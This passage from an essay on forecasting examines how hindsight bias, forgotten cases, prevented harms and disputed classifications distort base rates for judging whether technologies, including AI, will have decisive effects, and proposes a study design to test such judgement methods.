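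Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, the people who had read about the reported outcome thought it more likely, by an average of 10.8 points.

Asking people to ignore what they knew hardly helped. In the second experiment, students learned an outcome but had to answer as if they didn't know it. The average difference was still 9.2 points. In the third, they had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points.

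Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. A 2021 study with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found a fairly large effect, but studies in 2024 and 2025 failed to find one. The large study is a good reason to think the bias is real, but the two failures are a reason not to rely on its exact size.

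It is reasonable to revise an estimate somewhat after learning the outcome. Fischhoff imagines someone who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears that they have won a fifth. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory should rise from (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%, to (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. Any rise beyond that is hindsight bias.

Hindsight can make a useless method of judging past technologies look effective. Suppose an analyst studies ten technologies, three of which had decisive effects, and the evidence at the time justified a 30% chance of such effects for each. A judge who didn't know the outcomes would give 30% every time. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. A judge who knew the outcomes would therefore give about 46% to each of the three decisive cases, and probably less than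 30% to the others. That judge would seem able to identify decisive technologies, even though the evidence did not distinguish them from the rest.

Hindsight can also shift the estimated base rate. A coder who knows that Japan surrendered days after Hiroshima may find it hard to imagine any other cause for the surrender. If such coders classify all three disputed cases as decisive, the estimate rises from 33% to 58%.

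### Missing cases and prevented harms

Historians write a great deal about the railway but much less about inventions that people expected to matter and that then disappeared. Suppose the disputed cases count as "no", so the analyst has seven non-events, and suppose that an equal number have been forgotten. The full set then has 3 decisive cases out of 17, and the estimate falls from 33% to

(3 + 1)/(17 + 2) ≈ 21%.

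A second search for technological jumps suggests how much the measured rate can depend on which cases are selected. *a prior for technological discontinuities* lists 50 technologies, 12 of which had "big" jumps. Its author guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' list. Selection may explain only part of the gap, because AI Impacts counted trends rather than technologies.

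Mistakes about individual jumps probably matter less. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that she would be surprised if more careful work changed the list of ten major events by more than three.

The swine flu programme shows how missing cases can mislead a government. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. As far as scientists knew, every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. But a strain that infected a few people and died out might never have been noticed. The apparent base rate of 100% may therefore have left out strains like the one in 1976, which died out without causing an epidemic.

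Some warnings prompt action that prevents what they predict, and allowing for these cases raises the estimate. If two of the seven cases classified as "no" would have been decisive without a response, the number of decisive cases rises from three to five out of ten, and the estimate rises from 33% to (5 + 1)/12, or 50%. A company deciding whether safeguards are needed should use the higher figure, which estimates what would happen without them, while someone planning for what will actually happen should use the lower one, which allows for the usual response.

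It is often hard to tell whether a response prevented harm, as with the year 2000 bug. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. In 1978 American regulators ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add an ingredient that blocks the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals. The new rules may have prevented harm, but two critics later called the nitrite warning one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

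A case is easier to classify when people's response could not have changed the outcome. Planting more corn in 1971 did nothing to weaken the disease that farmers feared, so the disease's mild return shows that the forecast was wrong. Only 40 million of about 200 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, probably too few to explain why no epidemic came. An analyst can therefore classify cases more reliably by recording what people did in each one and whether they did enough of it to affect the outcome.

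### Who decides what happened?

Hansen and Tickner's collection also shows how much a base rate can depend on how cases are classified. The share of false alarms would stay at 4 in 88 (5%) if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be real dangers, but would rise to 36 in 88 (41%) if none did.

The range may be wider still, because some of the 28 "real" dangers are also disputed. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) argues that the original review counted highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Cox thinks this could explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they list their verdict on each one so that others can repeat the exercise.

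Their rule also makes it hard to classify a case as a false alarm. If there is a 60% chance that a danger was not real, the case goes into the uncertain group, and a reader who counts only the four accepted cases will treat it as if it were not a false alarm.

It is better to keep each disputed outcome as a probability. If the analyst gives each of the three disputed cases in the invented example a 50% chance of having been decisive, they add 1.5 to the three clear ones, and the estimate is

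(4.5 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 46%.

This is less misleading than either 33% or 58%, although it doesn't resolve the disputes. The analyst should also find out why coders disagree. If half of them think the atomic bomb ended the war and half think the Soviet invasion did, a probability of 50% describes their uncertainty fairly well. If they agree about the facts but mean different things by "decisive", they need a better definition.

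### Does AI belong in any of these collections?

A base rate is useful only if the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. A sceptic can point out that AI systems already help to build their successors, whereas people had to design every improvement to the railways. No earlier machine could write software, advise doctors and carry out a cyberattack by itself. If these differences affect how large or sudden the consequences will be, past cases such as bridges and saccharin are a poor guide.

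AI also fits into several groups of past cases, and each suggests a different rate. The substation model described earlier is a hacking tool, a weapon, a labour-saving machine and a piece of software. Someone who wants a high or a low estimate can choose the group that gives it. Even the four false alarms had little in common, and Hansen and Tickner concluded that "each risk is unique".

AI Impacts uses past cases as a starting point and then adjusts for evidence about AI. Suppose some new evidence is three times as likely if AI progress is going to jump as it is if progress won't jump. Someone who starts at 32% should move to about 59%, and someone who starts at 8% should move to about 21%. This is the right way to combine the two kinds of evidence, but the estimates are still far apart because they started from different collections of past cases.

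The sceptic's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on any single rate. But it does not show that a unique case cannot be compared with others, because every patient and every war is unique, and doctors and generals still learn from earlier ones.

Past cases can also test a method of judging. One method would be to call a capability decisive only if people understand the mechanism and the conditions for the effect already exist. Suppose researchers try this on ten past capabilities that proved decisive and ten that did not, and the method labels eight of the first group and two of the second as decisive. Because the researchers chose the size of each group, the result can't show how common decisive capabilities are. But it does show that the method labels capabilities as decisive four times as often when they are decisive as when they are not.

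If the method then gives a "yes" for an AI capability, the odds that it will have decisive effects should rise fourfold. Someone who began with a 10% estimate should move to 31%, and someone who began with 30% should move to 63%. Neither has to assume that decisive effects are as common for AI as for railways.

However, the factor of four applies to AI only if the evidence is about as informative for AI as it was for the older technologies. Kott and Perconti found that accuracy differed between information technologies and weapons, even in forecasts by the same authors. An earlier study they cite found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Researchers should therefore test a method separately in several fields. If it worked about equally well for medicines, engines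 and software, they would have more reason to trust it with AI.

### A study that would avoid these faults

No published study appears to have tested a method of judging AI capabilities in this way while guarding against all four faults. AI Impacts gathered its cases to learn about AI, but it measured how often jumps happened, not whether people could have recognised a decisive capability in advance.

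A better study would begin with a written rule for choosing cases. Researchers might list every new capability that three named science magazines called revolutionary in 1950, 1965, 1980 and 1995, and pick 100 at random. Since the rule depends on what people expected at the time, it would include failures as well as successes. It would miss capabilities that nobody thought important, so the researchers should add perhaps 20 picked at random from patents of the same years.

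They would then prepare a file on each case, using only documents from before a fixed date. Whoever compiles it should not know what happened afterwards, because the students in Fischhoff's study found different facts relevant depending on which outcome they believed had occurred. Judges would read the file and estimate the probability of a decisive effect.

Some judges will recognise a famous technology even without its name. Fischhoff avoided this by choosing events familiar enough for students to think about sensibly but too obscure for them to know the outcome. Researchers could do the same, and exclude answers from judges who say they recognised a case. They could also tell a few judges the real outcome and compare their answers with those of the other judges, which would show how strongly hindsight affects this task.

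A separate group of at least five coders would assess what happened. Working independently, each would give the probability that the effect was decisive and the probability that it would have been decisive if nobody had acted on the warning. Kott and Perconti also used independent assessors, but when the assessors disagreed, one verdict generally prevailed. It would be better to keep the disagreement and use the logarithmic rule to score each judge against the coders' average probability.

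Finally, the researchers would use half the cases to develop their method and the other half to test it. Otherwise they might adjust the method until it fitted the atomic bomb and the electric motor perfectly, without learning whether it works on new technologies. They should also compare it with the simplest alternative, which is to assign every case the average rate of decisive effects. With 120 cases, the test half would have 60, and if a quarter of those were decisive, the researchers would be testing the method on only 15 decisive cases. A success rate of 80% on 15 cases is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so even this study could distinguish a good method from a poor one but not from a slightly better one.

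Past AI warnings are too few and too recent for such a test. Researchers could still start one for AI now by saving the evidence about each new capability on the day it is announced and immediately asking judges for probabilities. They should not count on people to remember their earlier judgements accurately. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Up to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.
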